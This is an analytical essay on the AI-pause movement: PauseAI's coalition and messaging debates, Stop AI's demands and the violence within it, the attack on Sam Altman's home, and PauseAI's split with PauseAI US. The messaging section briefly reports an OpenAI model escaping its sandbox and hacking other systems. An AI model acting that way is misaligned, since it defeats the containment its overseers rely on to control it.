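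The commenter clone of saturn thought this amounted to telling people to accept extinction unless they had a foolproof plan. Tsvi rejected that summary. Another participant argued that even captured regulation would mean less of a race than no regulation. Tsvi replied that it might leave the companies more entrenched, or China alone in the lead. The other participant agreed that either outcome would be a worse starting point for good rules, but saw this as a reason to regulate carefully rather than give up on regulation. Someone in the chat had apparently preferred quiet diplomacy to a public movement because it would be harder for outsiders to take over.

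Da Rui took the concern more seriously than clone of saturn did. She accepted that good intentions do not make action better than inaction, and that PauseAI has to show its approach is robust. But she said PauseAI was not building a blob. By a blob she meant a mass of people who occasionally take small actions, or who share a grievance without a clear demand, as at Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest against inequality. Such people show politicians little commitment and drift away when they feel that somebody is only using them.

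Her main safeguard is a "tamper-evident" demand, meaning that people would notice if someone changed it. Policy groups would go through serious treaty proposals looking for ways to subvert them. She also relies on sharing power between the centre and the chapters, staying out of party politics, and training members to expect tricks from the industry. The engaged volunteers she knows are thinking of their children's lives, and she doubts a publicity campaign would easily win them over.

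These precautions are sensible for an organisation, but Tsvi's argument was about a much larger group. Most of its members will never sign PauseAI's code of conduct or join a call with a chapter lead, and they have no brand licence for PauseAI to revoke. A treaty with a generous exemption might satisfy them.

A movement concerned only with extinction could also be captured this way, but a coalition gives the companies more people to buy off separately. They could offer royalties to artists and retraining to workers, leaving PauseAI with fewer allies when it objects to the exemption. But partners from older movements have seen such tactics before, like the former climate campaigner who warned the chapters about greenwashing. So far, the capture argument rests on one disputed historical example and a plausible story. Nobody has tested it on an AI movement, and nobody really can until governments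 start to negotiate.

### What happens when new members care about something else?

PauseAI's own members could change its message without outside help if enough of them wanted a different one. The director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances. This is only an impression, but the director meets the new members and has no obvious reason to exaggerate.

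*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered American voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter expected extinction but did not rank AI among their top issues, which leaves roughly 2% who did both. So most of the people who care a lot about AI do not think it is likely to kill everyone, and a group that recruits people who care about AI should expect many at its meetings who do not think extinction is likely.

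The Australian chapter deals with this through its message to politicians and journalists. Its director, a maths teacher who began contacting politicians in early 2025, said the chapter tries to keep that core message on extinction, whatever else they bring up.

Another co-founder described how this works in practice. New volunteers get sample emails and can compare the replies others received. An experienced volunteer will go with them to a first meeting with a politician, or go in their place. A volunteer in Tasmania was offered a meeting after sending a single letter and asked one of the founders to attend. The chapter can therefore have members with all sorts of views and still send people who know the argument about extinction.

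One of the February marchers, who was otherwise considering a donation, thought the British approach was different. The marcher complained that PauseAI was there to talk about extinction but had not done so. The marcher approved of marching with other groups and expected some bad speeches from a diverse crowd. The marcher had also seen British campaigns to contact members of Parliament that did not mention extinction, and suggested that the Australians give the British some advice. One of the Australians asked a volunteer who attends the federation's meetings to raise it there.

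The Australian method keeps the message steady, but it may give politicians the wrong idea of why voters support a pause. Da Rui and Fournes say that the people who brief politicians make the argument, while the constituency shows how many voters are behind it. They draw on Charles Tilly, a scholar of social movements, who held that politicians take a movement seriously when it displays worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. A broad coalition adds numbers but loses some unity. If half of a chapter's members are chiefly worried about something else, a politician who assumes they all fear extinction will overestimate how many voters do. Those members may still want the pause, but they might not remember at the next election whether the politician voted for a treaty.

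In the same discussion, someone answering for PauseAI called its real product "a large constituency that groks", or thoroughly understands, catastrophic risk. On this view, the pause is a means of organising that constituency, and welcoming people who join over copyright succeeds only if many of them later come to share the main concern. PauseAI has published no figures on how many do. A chapter could easily find out by asking its members what worries them most when they join and again a year later.

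A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, offered a different defence. The commenter argued that a public movement about AI will form anyway, and that if PauseAI does not lead it, another group will, perhaps over jobs or copyright. On this view, it is better for the movement to concentrate on catastrophe, even if some of its members do not. This is a good reason for PauseAI to exist and to keep talking about extinction, but a weak reason for it to share a stage with campaigners who have other concerns.

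### Does talk of extinction put people off?

Other campaigners have the opposite worry, that PauseAI's main message is so unappealing that insisting on it keeps potential allies away. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, which found that the public ranks existential risk last among its concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. According to the entrepreneur's essay, Seismic also surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries and found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. The survey predates Coxon's resignation, which brought the subject back into the news in September 2026, so the figure may be out of date.

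Social Change Lab's trial was about action as well as opinion. After people had read about a harm, the researchers measured how willing they were to do something about it. They had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives some of the scores on the Lab's index:

| Harm | Willingness to act (index) |
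|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job loss | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

These are scores on a scale, not percentages of people. Extinction came last. Job loss did worse than campaigners might expect, since it was the harm people mentioned first when unprompted. The researchers also found that anger predicted action but anxiety did not. That is awkward for PauseAI, which has good reasons to avoid angering people and whose main subject tends to make them anxious.

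More than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition by the end of the study, so the Lab had evidence of what people did as well as what they said they would do. But the petition asked for AI regulation, and somebody angry about water use can sign that without wanting a treaty on frontier training. The trial does not show that they would come to want one.

Trippenbach and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and also found that existential risk mobilised them least. Messages about jobs and children did best. The two studies' results on jobs conflict, which matters to PauseAI because it built a campaign around jobs in several countries. The Lab's trial was more than three times the size and deserves more weight in Britain, but it is a poor guide to France. When the entrepreneur's essay appeared, nobody had run a comparable trial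 on a representative sample of Americans.

The essay also compares PauseAI's march in February, which drew about 300 people, with a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which got more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The essay treats this as the Lab's finding "written in behaviour". The comparison is poor because signing a petition takes a minute, while a march takes most of a Saturday. The Pennsylvanians were also trying to stop one building, which a local authority can do, and people may prefer campaigns they can win.

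Talk of extinction seems to put politicians off less. ControlAI, with a team of three, used that argument to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures publicly. One person who answered Matrice had thought that talking about existential risk could be counterproductive with policymakers, because there are few policies to offer them apart from a pause. ControlAI's results suggest otherwise, at least in private meetings, where somebody can explain the argument properly. The commenter from CeSIA noticed that the Future of Life Institute's statement against superintelligence attracted far more signatures than PauseAI's similar one. PauseAI's difficulty may therefore have more to do with its reputation or size than with the subject.

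Campaigners could compromise by starting with nearer harms and raising extinction later. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that ordinary fears about jobs, cyberattacks and mass surveillance are connected to the fear of losing control. One version of that fear is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI takes over their work and decisions. Someone worried about losing their job to AI is already worried about the first stage of this process. The entrepreneur's essay similarly suggests that a parent who first worries about AI companions may come to see why nobody can make such systems completely safe.

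PauseAI's talking points already follow this order, which suits some harms much better than others. A spokesperson can move from surveillance to loss of control in a sentence or two, but moving there from water use would mean changing the subject. The essay presents its hope about the parent as a bet, and the published trials do not test it. They compare one message with another, but PauseAI needs to know what people think after hearing both, and whether they then support a treaty.

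A survey could answer that fairly cheaply. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its funding proposal on Manifund, Social Change Lab budgeted about $13,000 to recruit participants for message experiments. It warned that messages that work in a survey may fail in the real world, and it also planned to interview campaigners and compare earlier movements about nuclear technology, genetically modified crops and biotechnology. Those histories may be a better guide to the objections about policy and capture, because they can show what allies did when a government or an industry offered some of them a deal.

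## Why has PauseAI argued over its own slogans?

On 13 May 2024, about twenty PauseAI supporters tried out chants outside the British government's technology department in London. One chant began "What do we want? Safe AI! When do we want it?" Nobody had an answer ready until someone suggested "Later?" The group conferred and changed the chant to "What do we want? Pause AI! When do we want it? Now!" Wired reported the scene, and Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?* quoted it the next day.

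They sorted the muddle out quickly. The first chant had failed because PauseAI's supporters want safe AI but think that nobody knows how to build it, so they can hardly demand it now. The second chant works better because they can demand a pause now, but it no longer mentions anything they hope to get from AI, and somebody who never wants the technology could shout it too.

Other chants have been blunter. In a video of another protest, people chanted "OpenAI sucks! Anthropic sucks! Mistral sucks!" and called Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who run Google DeepMind and Anthropic, reckless. A critic in the forum thread *What are some criticisms of PauseAI* found this juvenile and unlikely to build the relationships that campaigners need. The critic also remembered protesters calling executives evil, but withdrew the claim when someone pointed out that the video did not show it. "Reckless" at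 least follows from PauseAI's argument, since it describes what the companies are doing. How far campaigners should go in condemning individuals later became part of the quarrel with PauseAI US.

### "Pause" and "stop"

A pause is normally temporary, so someone who hopes that AI will cure diseases can support one without giving up that hope. The word therefore suits a movement that says it is full of techno-optimists. "Stop" doesn't imply that development will resume, which suits people who would be glad if more powerful AI never arrived.

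Campaigners use both words loosely, though. Holly Elmore took "pause" from the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which asked for at least six months, and she was encouraged by polls that showed high agreement with the idea. But she says PauseAI has always wanted an indefinite pause, until it is safe to resume. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she defined the pause as "an indefinite global pause" on developing AI more advanced than the systems that already existed. Some people who told pollsters in 2023 that they liked the idea may have meant a much shorter pause.

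*Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate among specialists, says that everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, but they could not agree on what "pause" meant, whether a pause was possible or whether it would help. There was somewhat more agreement that a successful pause would involve governments banning frontier models, for example those trained with more computing power than GPT-4.

Others say "stop" and mean much the same as Elmore. *Stop AI*, an introductory essay that happens to share its name with a protest group, defines stopping AI in a footnote as "instituting an indefinite global pause". On its values page, PauseAI itself asks to "halt" frontier development, and in its FAQ it asks for a "ban" on more powerful general systems. Each demand comes with conditions for resuming, which define the policy more than the choice of verb does.

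A second essay from the same newsletter, *What happens after we stop AI*, argues that campaigners need not settle those conditions yet. It compares stopping AI to putting out a house fire, which you do before deciding whether to go on living there and, last of all, "whether or not to turn on the burner again". The essay also argues that waiting makes political sense, because most people could support stopping AI but may have very different ideas about its role afterwards.

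This is a frank defence of an incomplete slogan. But a family that puts out a kitchen fire usually expects to cook there again, whereas some people who want to stop AI don't want its development to resume. PauseAI has gone further than the essay recommends by naming two conditions, safety and democratic control.

One reader thought "Stop AI" was a poor slogan for a different reason, which was that it leaves people thinking things are bad and can at best get worse more slowly. The reader wanted campaigners to start with what AI should do and then stop whatever does not fit. PauseAI's leaders say they want a positive demand too, but neither "pause" nor "stop" gives people much idea of the future they would get.

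### Stop AI

The protest group Stop AI uses "stop" to mean a permanent stop. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded it in 2024, after PauseAI refused to let them break the law. Morgan (2026) reports in UnHerd that the two met through PauseAI and bonded over the idea of civil resistance. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, PauseAI US says it has not worked with Stop AI since the group began.

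Stop AI wants 3.5% of the population to protest actively and peacefully, a threshold it takes from research on movements that overthrew governments. In its proposal, Stop AI argues that a small group could halt development by repeatedly barricading the entrances of AI companies and data centres. It promises never to turn violent. In February 2025, police arrested three of its protesters, including Reichstadter, after they blocked OpenAI's doors.

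The two groups split over tactics, but their demands differ as well:

| | PauseAI | Stop AI |
|---|---|---|
| New frontier models | No training until they are safe and under democratic control | Permanent ban |
| Existing general models | Almost all stay legal | Destroy those as capable as GPT-4 or more so |
| Narrow systems | Exempt from the pause | Allowed only below a very low limit on training |
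| AI-generated pictures and text | Not covered by the pause | Ban them and destroy what exists |
| Protests | Must obey the law | Peaceful blockades |

The limit for narrow systems is 10^12 operations. Stop AI compares this with Watson, the IBM computer that won Jeopardy! in 2011, but it seems to confuse a computer's speed with the total computation used in training. Taken literally, the limit would allow little more than a program that recognises handwritten digits, and would rule out most of the medical scanners that PauseAI wants to keep. Stop AI says it does "not necessarily" want to ban all AI. It would phase out the larger systems gradually to avoid a collapse of infrastructure, although it adds that such a collapse would be better than extinction.

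It opposes AI for many reasons besides extinction, including mass unemployment and the loss of purpose that could follow, threats to democracy, surveillance, scams, sexual images of people who never consented, and the use of writers', actors' and artists' work without permission. It would let members of a profession vote to keep an AI tool out of their work. An illustrator who wants image generators gone would find much more to agree with here than in PauseAI's demand for a treaty.

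The groups also disagree about whether safe superintelligence is possible. PauseAI accepts that it might be and would let development resume if researchers found a way to make it safe. Stop AI says that no experiment could prove that such a system would stay safe forever, so nobody should build one. It wants a new American agency to supervise AI, staffed only by people who believe that the problem of controlling it cannot be solved. A discovery could then persuade the agency to lift the ban only if its staff gave up that belief.

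This certainty put off some natural allies. When Stop AI announced a blockade of OpenAI in October 2024, it put the chance that artificial general intelligence would cause extinction above 99%. In the discussion of *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, one reader praised the protesters but wished they would drop the figure, because even PauseAI's supporters would have to say they agreed with Stop AI except on that point. Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, defended the reasoning. Another participant objected that people and automated systems can notice and correct errors, as they do in semiconductor factories, so failures need not build up until everyone is dead. Ellen answered that factories have to stay safe enough for the people who run them, and that machines able to maintain themselves would no longer have that constraint.

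Stop AI then had its own argument about doom. It had carried a banner reading "AI Will Kill Us All" and chanted "Stop AI or We're All Gonna Die". After Matthew Hall, known as Yakko, became its leader in autumn 2025, the group began to talk more about other harms. Hall thought that people who get too scared "just kind of shut down". Wynd Kaufmyn, another organiser, told Morgan that the group now discussed scepticism about AI as a big-tent issue that included weapons, surveillance, resource use and job loss. Surveillance and job loss already appear in Stop AI's written proposal, so for those two the change was mainly in emphasis.

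Kirchner apparently saw this as a retreat and walked out of a planning meeting in November 2025. According to Morgan, he later came back, asked for access to the group's money and hit Hall when he did not get it. Stop AI expelled him. Hall said Kirchner had told him "the non-violence ship has sailed for me", and a member warned the police that Kirchner might be a danger to people at AI companies. OpenAI locked down its offices, though members said they knew of no specific threat. Kirchner was still missing three months later. His friends described a man under great stress who feared that AI would harm his sister. Nobody can know how much the slogans had to do with it, but Ellen publicly asked campaigners to stop saying that AI might kill everyone by 2027.

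Transformer's guide, published that same month, originally grouped PauseAI with Stop AI as "anti-AI". PauseAI supporters complained in the comments. One quoted the FAQ's passage about techno-optimists, and another wrote, "Pause AI is not anti-AI, we are anti-AGI". Transformer added a note that the groups do not all oppose every form of AI. The supporters had a fair point, because Stop AI wants to ban much more than PauseAI does. But a passer-by who sees "Pause AI" on a placard cannot know that it refers only to the most powerful general systems.

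### Why PauseAI removed "temporary"

Until September 2025, PauseAI's public statement called for a temporary pause, and the press repeated the word "temporary". When about twenty members met in Parliament Square in February 2025, Valentine Jones reported in *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI* that they wanted a temporary halt. Transformer was still quoting the old wording two months after PauseAI changed it.

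In its September newsletter, PauseAI explained that some people "reasonably felt" the word implied that safety would come quite soon. It said that the new wording was clearer but that its position had not changed. More than 700 people had already signed the statement, and PauseAI invited any who disliked the change to email to have their names removed.

The explanation is convincing but incomplete. Elmore had been asking for an indefinite pause all along, and PauseAI had never set an end date. Removing "temporary" made the statement more honest, because the word suggested that the pause would certainly end. PauseAI could not promise that, since it admits that the alignment problem may have no solution.

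It also made the statement less reassuring to techno-optimists. The halt is now a pause only because the statement sets conditions for ending it. If researchers and governments can't meet those conditions, the treaty permanently bans frontier training, and someone who hoped that a more powerful AI would cure their illness would be no better off than under Stop AI's proposal.

PauseAI and Stop AI still differ in principle. A breakthrough in alignment would give PauseAI's members a reason to argue for resuming development, at least once the political condition was met, while Stop AI would still oppose it. But people who signed because they wanted a break of a year or two may not have noticed that the word they relied on had been removed. They remain on the list unless they read the newsletter and wrote in.

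In the same issue, PauseAI discussed hunger strikes outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Reichstadter, who had left Stop AI the month before, started the first one. PauseAI said that it was not behind the strikes and that it was hard to know which tactics worked best, but that it had "a huge amount of respect" for the strikers. It did not criticise the strikes, which were legal.

### Is "pause" bad politics?

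Some people who fear AI think the word "pause" is a mistake even if the policy is right. *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics* (Clare, 2023) compares the campaign with opposition to new housing in England. The most effective group there calls itself the Campaign to Protect Rural England, not Pause Housebuilding. In the 1940s it helped shape a planning system that makes it hard for developers to get permission to build.

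Clare suggested something similar for AI. Companies would have to prove to planners that their models were safe, and go through independent audits, ethics reviews and environmental assessments. They might also have to compensate people whose livelihoods they disrupted. If no company could meet these requirements, development would stop for a while without anyone having asked for a halt. Clare thought this would be harder to argue against than a pause and closer to what worried people want, since many of them are excited about what AI could do.

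Readers on the EA Forum raised several objections:

- Builders are much less powerful than AI companies, and housing is not part of a contest between countries.
- Opponents of nuclear power and genetically modified crops succeeded while openly opposing the technology.
- Heavy paperwork might only hold back the most responsible companies, leaving the field to others.
- If nobody can prove that a model is safe, then a rule requiring proof is a pause anyway.

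The last point shows how small the difference in policy is. PauseAI's 2024 proposal also required developers to prove safety to an agency before training a large model. Clare would mainly change the name campaigners use for it. One reply gave survey estimates that 51% of Americans backed a pause on AI research and 25% opposed it, while 70% favoured a regulator like the one for medicines and 21% did not. These estimates support Clare a little, because regulation was more popular, though a pause also had majority support.

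The kind of campaign Clare describes would also be awkward for PauseAI, which promises to say what it believes. Clare describes rules that "ostensibly" aim to prevent harm. A campaigner who wanted them mainly because no company could meet them would be hiding that reason.

Leicht, who works on international AI policy, made a harsher case in *Press Play To Continue* in spring 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop data centre construction in the United States. Leicht thinks a pause appeals to the populist left and right but repels the moderates whose votes it needs, and that moderates could even publicly condemn it to show that their own proposals are not against technology. Some Democrats called the bill "idiocy" within hours of its introduction.

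Leicht worries more about what would happen if such a bill passed. Campaigners who fear extinction would be one of the weaker groups in the coalition, so they would lose most arguments about the details. Politicians facing an election would take the quick win, a national moratorium, and leave the treaty for later. Development would then move to countries that had not paused, perhaps less democratic ones. Leicht considers this worse than no pause.

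Defenders of a pause often answer that an extreme demand makes milder ones look reasonable, which scholars call a radical flank effect. Extreme groups can also damage the moderates. Leicht replies that the effect occurs only if moderates share the radicals' broad aim, and that no moderate politicians are offering a gentler version of the pause. If these politicians borrowed anything from the radicals, it would probably be the worry about jobs.

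*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* responds that this assumes politics will stay roughly as it is, even though public concern about AI is growing fast. Its author expects the American national security establishment to resist a pause by the United States alone, and thinks the president would either veto such a pause or negotiate an international one. The author also asks what Leicht would do if the audits he prefers showed that a system was too dangerous. The author believes that a movement against AI is coming anyway, and that people who fear extinction should therefore join it and try to steer it.

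Leicht agreed about the movement but disagreed about the steering. He thought the prediction about the president and the security establishment was far too specific to rely on. Campaigners could easily be strong enough to make the pause popular but too weak to secure the international part, which is politically demanding and offers nothing to people who are simply angry at technology companies.

PauseAI demands a treaty and "never a unilateral pause", so its written position already addresses Leicht's main worry, but its slogan does not. A politician who stops data centres in one country can truthfully claim to have met the demand of people shouting "Pause AI! Now!", even if nobody has spoken to China. Leicht's prediction about what Congress would do is less certain, and the essay is right that a sharp change in public opinion could prove it wrong.

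### What should a spokesperson say first?

PauseAI promises not to "sugarcoat" its message, and says it can be honest because it has no stake in an AI company. Yet in its 2026 guide, PauseAI has spokespeople start with AI that writes emails, makes pictures and replaces customer service workers, before saying that this is just the beginning.

The pledge and the advice are compatible if the spokesperson gives the whole argument, but stopping after the customer service jobs would be sugarcoating. Starting with the familiar part is ordinary good teaching. Two of the three examples are illustrations of what AI can do, not complaints, and PauseAI's argument starts there. The guide also suggests that spokespeople cite the companies' own predictions, which makes the warning sound less like PauseAI's invention.

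Research on messaging gives PauseAI good reason to start this way. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* suggests that warnings of extinction leave people unmoved because they avoid thinking about death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and can't see themselves in the story.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) comes closer to testing the order itself. In July and August 2026, the firm tested messages about AI in focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women. The story that worked with all of them began with present problems such as jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children. It then moved to an OpenAI model that had escaped its sandbox, a closed test environment, and hacked others, and finally to future catastrophe.

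The middle step would be a useful addition to PauseAI's guide. Listeners who hear "This is just the beginning" have to take the speaker's word for where AI is going, whereas the model's escape has already happened. But Engagious was looking for support for safety guardrails, which are much easier to agree to than an international halt. And people who like a message in a focus group may still do nothing about it.

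PauseAI's own experience of campaigning on familiar harms is less encouraging. One organiser at PauseAI Global had expected people who joined for other reasons to come to fear extinction too, much as people who turn vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. The organiser got PauseAI's material shared in Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group of about 80,000 people, but nobody took it up. Media campaigns about copyright also got little attention. After thinking about it for about a year, the organiser concluded that extinction should be "front-and-centre" in everything PauseAI does.

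One failed appeal to artists does not outweigh trials with thousands of people, and it may have failed because the artists noticed that a pause would not affect existing image generators. The organiser still allowed protests about other issues, provided that they connected those issues to extinction. When PauseAI protested in 2025 about Google DeepMind breaking its safety commitments, the signs, the speeches and a comic sketch all mentioned extinction.

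PauseAI has since tried both approaches, running a campaign that started from jobs and a march in November 2026 that had extinction in its name. A march can put that word on every banner, but a spokesperson on the radio may have only two minutes, and might never mention extinction if most of that time goes to talking about emails and customer service.

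## Why did PauseAI break with PauseAI US?

Around the start of September 2026, PauseAI Global publicly withdrew its support for the leaders of PauseAI US, Holly Elmore and her team. Maxime Fournes wrote in an email to supporters that PauseAI "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership" but looked forward to building more with its supporters, "including those of you based in the US". By about 4 September people were arguing over the announcement on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who fear that AI could cause extinction. Fournes could not dismiss Elmore because the two organisations are legally separate. PauseAI US kept its name.

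Fournes wrote that PauseAI endorses pointing out harmful actions but condemns attacks on people's character. He considered such attacks incompatible with "our fundamental commitment to nonviolence". He also thought that a movement could not win by "vilifying the people we're trying to bring to the table", and that "personal drama and shaming" could not sustain a broad movement. He thought the AI safety community was starting to come round to a pause, and that PauseAI should make that easy.

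He quoted little of what Elmore had said, so readers had to guess which remarks he meant. It is unclear whether PauseAI US has formally replied, but Elmore had already defended her approach many times.

The two organisations had been drifting apart for months. In June, da Rui and Fournes noted in one sentence that PauseAI US was a distinct entity with a different approach, which some readers thought was not enough. One, commenting on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, doubted that the public would see any difference and expected each group's good deeds to affect the other's reputation. Another asked PauseAI Global to be more open about its history with PauseAI US while it was raising money.

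Bad impressions spread in the same way. After the break, one person recalled hesitating to join PauseAI UK because they had assumed PauseAI endorsed Elmore's approach. Another had disliked PauseAI for perhaps a year because of what the American group had done. Both follow these arguments closely enough to comment on them, so the confusion is probably worse among people who only see the name on a placard.

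### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, somebody tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to Goldman, the 20-year-old suspect also went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. Reporters found he had used PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI said he had never been a member, and that none of his 34 messages over two years contained an explicit call to violence. In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

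Elmore was on her way to Washington in April for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the questions began. She called the attack horrible and felt "really smeared" by the supposed connection. At that point she was the one who needed people to tell the two organisations apart, and she pointed out that the server was global and separate from the channels PauseAI US uses for organising.

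Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher and longtime critic of both PauseAI and Stop AI, told Goldman that Elmore had never advocated violence but was "raising the stakes about doom". Weiss-Blatt thinks apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. Her criticism applies to any warning of imminent extinction, however polite, and PauseAI Global could not answer it just by being nicer to executives. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, thought it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups.

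After the attack, PauseAI called violence morally wrong in its statement *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*. It said it also rejects personal attacks because they are unethical, not because they would fail to help its cause. It promised to bring "citizens, civil society, politicians and industry" to the table.

PauseAI says that many people in AI companies feel trapped in a race they cannot stop, and that some of its own staff and volunteers used to be among them. It cites Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as people who share its concern about extinction. If the race is the problem, the people in it are possible allies, and insulting them wastes a chance to win their support.

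PauseAI did not name Elmore in the statement, and nobody has shown that the attack led to the break. But the rule against personal attacks was already public months before Fournes applied it to her organisation.

### Elmore's case for calling people out

Elmore did not always object to people who work for AI companies. In 2016 she thought that effective altruists should, on balance, try to place safety-minded people inside OpenAI. Elmore (2025), in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, explained why she had changed her mind:

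1. When the companies were small, a few careful employees had some chance of shaping their culture.
2. After ChatGPT, the product was extremely valuable and the race was on. One new recruit cannot redirect a company of a thousand people that has duties to its investors.
3. The influence goes the other way, as money, prestige and colleagues change what the recruit believes.
4. The worst harm is silence. People who work for the companies, hope to work for them or have friends there stop warning the public.

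She concluded that such people should quit. A reader asked whether less careful replacements would make the companies more dangerous. Elmore expected almost nothing to change inside the companies, but she expected the AI safety movement to become "less impotent".

Others thought she had overstated her case. One listed things a safety-conscious employee could do, such as doing well-resourced safety research or alerting governments to danger. Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that working at a frontier company can also give someone a better platform, since people pay more attention to a safety paper from Google DeepMind than to one from an unknown group. Elmore was not very interested in safety papers. She thinks the science will not be ready in time, and that what matters is whether society comes to regard training ever bigger models as wrong.

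Another reader, Jason, had no opinion on whether everybody should quit but took the warning about corruption seriously. He suggested that employees live on far less than their salary, keep enough friends outside the company and announce in advance what would make them reconsider. These precautions seem sensible, and they would also let outsiders judge employees more fairly than by where they work.

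PauseAI Global could have published much of this argument. Fournes reportedly wants the public to see working in AI as antisocial, and has written that he "would be happy to see more people freaking out about AI". So the two leaders agree about the danger and largely agree about working in AI. But Elmore's tone is different. In the same post she called people who hope to influence the companies "deluded" and compared their work to that of "a henchman for a supervillain megaproject".

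She also applied the argument to individuals. Joe Carlsmith, a well-known researcher on AI risk, announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic, and wrote at length about his doubts. He thought the technology had a significant chance of destroying humanity's future. Elmore's public response was "Sellout". The interviewer in *The moral critic of the AI industry* had felt some sympathy for Carlsmith, and found Elmore's bluntness clarifying because it raised the question of whether that sympathy was too generous.

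Elmore also condemns people who are merely friendly with the companies. In *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, her farewell to effective altruism, she wrote that she would not be friends with anyone who worked for an AI lab, or go to parties where she had to be nice to them, though she would still help anyone who wanted to leave. On X, she wrote that it is wrong even "to have friends who have a stake in disempowering or destroying humanity", and that there is no right way to deliver this criticism, because people don't want to hear it. In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, she similarly complained that effective altruists used objections to her manners to avoid listening.

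According to a critic's summary, she argued in another post that the world is in an emergency, that polite criticism is too easy to ignore, that an angry confrontation may be the first step towards changing someone's mind, and that calling people out brings in donations and recruits. The critic did not find these arguments decisive. The point about recruits is close to what Fournes objected to when he wrote of a movement fuelled by personal drama.

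The farewell hurt some of her supporters. One had given PauseAI $30,000, partly because of things Elmore had written, and told her that writing off such people was a bad idea. Another cited a survey of EA Forum users in which 13% wanted nobody ever to build artificial general intelligence, 26% wanted some form of pause now and 21% wanted one if a particular event or threshold occurred. Only 5% wanted to speed up. By those figures, about 60% of the community she was leaving already supported a ban or a pause, at least conditionally. A defender replied that she was criticising people who believe AI may well kill everyone but stay on good terms with the AI companies. The survey doesn't show how many of the 60% do that.

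### May a campaign judge people's character?

Many people on LessWrong who disliked Elmore's approach also disliked Fournes's reason for rejecting it. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, called it absurd to treat attacks on character as a kind of violence. He thinks people can't cooperate ethically unless they can judge each other's character, and that neglecting this helped the AI safety movement become ideologically captured.

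PauseAI's own campaigns suggest that Ngo has a point. At the London march in February, PauseAI UK asked the heads of AI companies to promise that they would pause if everyone else did. Such a promise is useful only if the executive who makes it can be trusted, so a campaigner who is not allowed to discuss an executive's honesty cannot tell the public how far to rely on the promise.

One participant proposed a compromise in which an organisation would limit itself to claims that anyone can check, such as that a company dropped a safety commitment, and leave it to individuals to say whom they distrust. PauseAI can verify the broken commitment, but it does not know what all its members think of the person who broke it. The compromise would suit a broad coalition, since an artist and an engineer can agree on what a company did without agreeing on what sort of person runs it. But according to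 another participant, Elmore has said that her personal criticisms do represent her organisation.

Actions are also hard to separate from character in practice. In an earlier discussion, *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people*, someone drew up a list of acceptable and unacceptable criticisms, which allowed "The work you're doing is evil" but not "You're evil". However, the list also allowed campaigners to tell people who ignore expert warnings that they are "being a disgusting creep". That is worded as a criticism of behaviour, but few engineers would find it more welcoming than "You're evil".

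Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and belongs to PauseAI US, defended much of what Elmore does. He had interviewed her in mid-2026, about nine months after the launch of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He introduced her in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic* as someone who had stopped giving AI insiders the benefit of the doubt. In the interview she criticized Eliezer Yudkowsky, the book's co-author, and Shapira himself, among others.

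Shapira thinks many of Elmore's judgments follow from premises that most AI safety campaigners accept. If superintelligence is likely to kill everyone soon, someone who helps to build it is doing something terrible, and other people may judge them for it. Another participant replied that it also matters whether the person knows the work is wrong, which is hard to establish when people are good at deceiving themselves. Shapira admitted that Elmore sometimes judges people without giving enough reasons to convince a neutral reader. He had told her so on the podcast, and they still disagree about it.

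Yudkowsky supported the separation. He denied that it was petty infighting and wrote that in PauseAI Global's position he would be "frantic to sever ties with PauseAI US" and would probably change his organisation's name to do it. When Ngo pressed him, he said he was not endorsing every paragraph of the email. Their positions are compatible, because PauseAI Global may have had good reasons to leave and still have explained them with a rule that is too broad.

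### A place at the table, or a trial?

Readers also argued about the phrase about bringing people "to the table". One critic asked why a popular movement would want the AI companies there, since their employees should have one vote each, like everyone else. Another reader guessed that Fournes did not mean a negotiating table. But PauseAI had listed "industry" among the stakeholders in its April statement, so it probably wants the companies to take part in some way.

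Governments would sign the treaty, and they do not need Altman's permission to do so. PauseAI has a better reason to stay on speaking terms with lower-ranking employees at AI companies. A safety researcher might publish a paper that PauseAI could show to politicians as evidence that development should stop, or an employee might know about a secret training run. Elmore invites employees to contact her if they want to "spill dirt" or need help leaving, but they have to want to talk to her.

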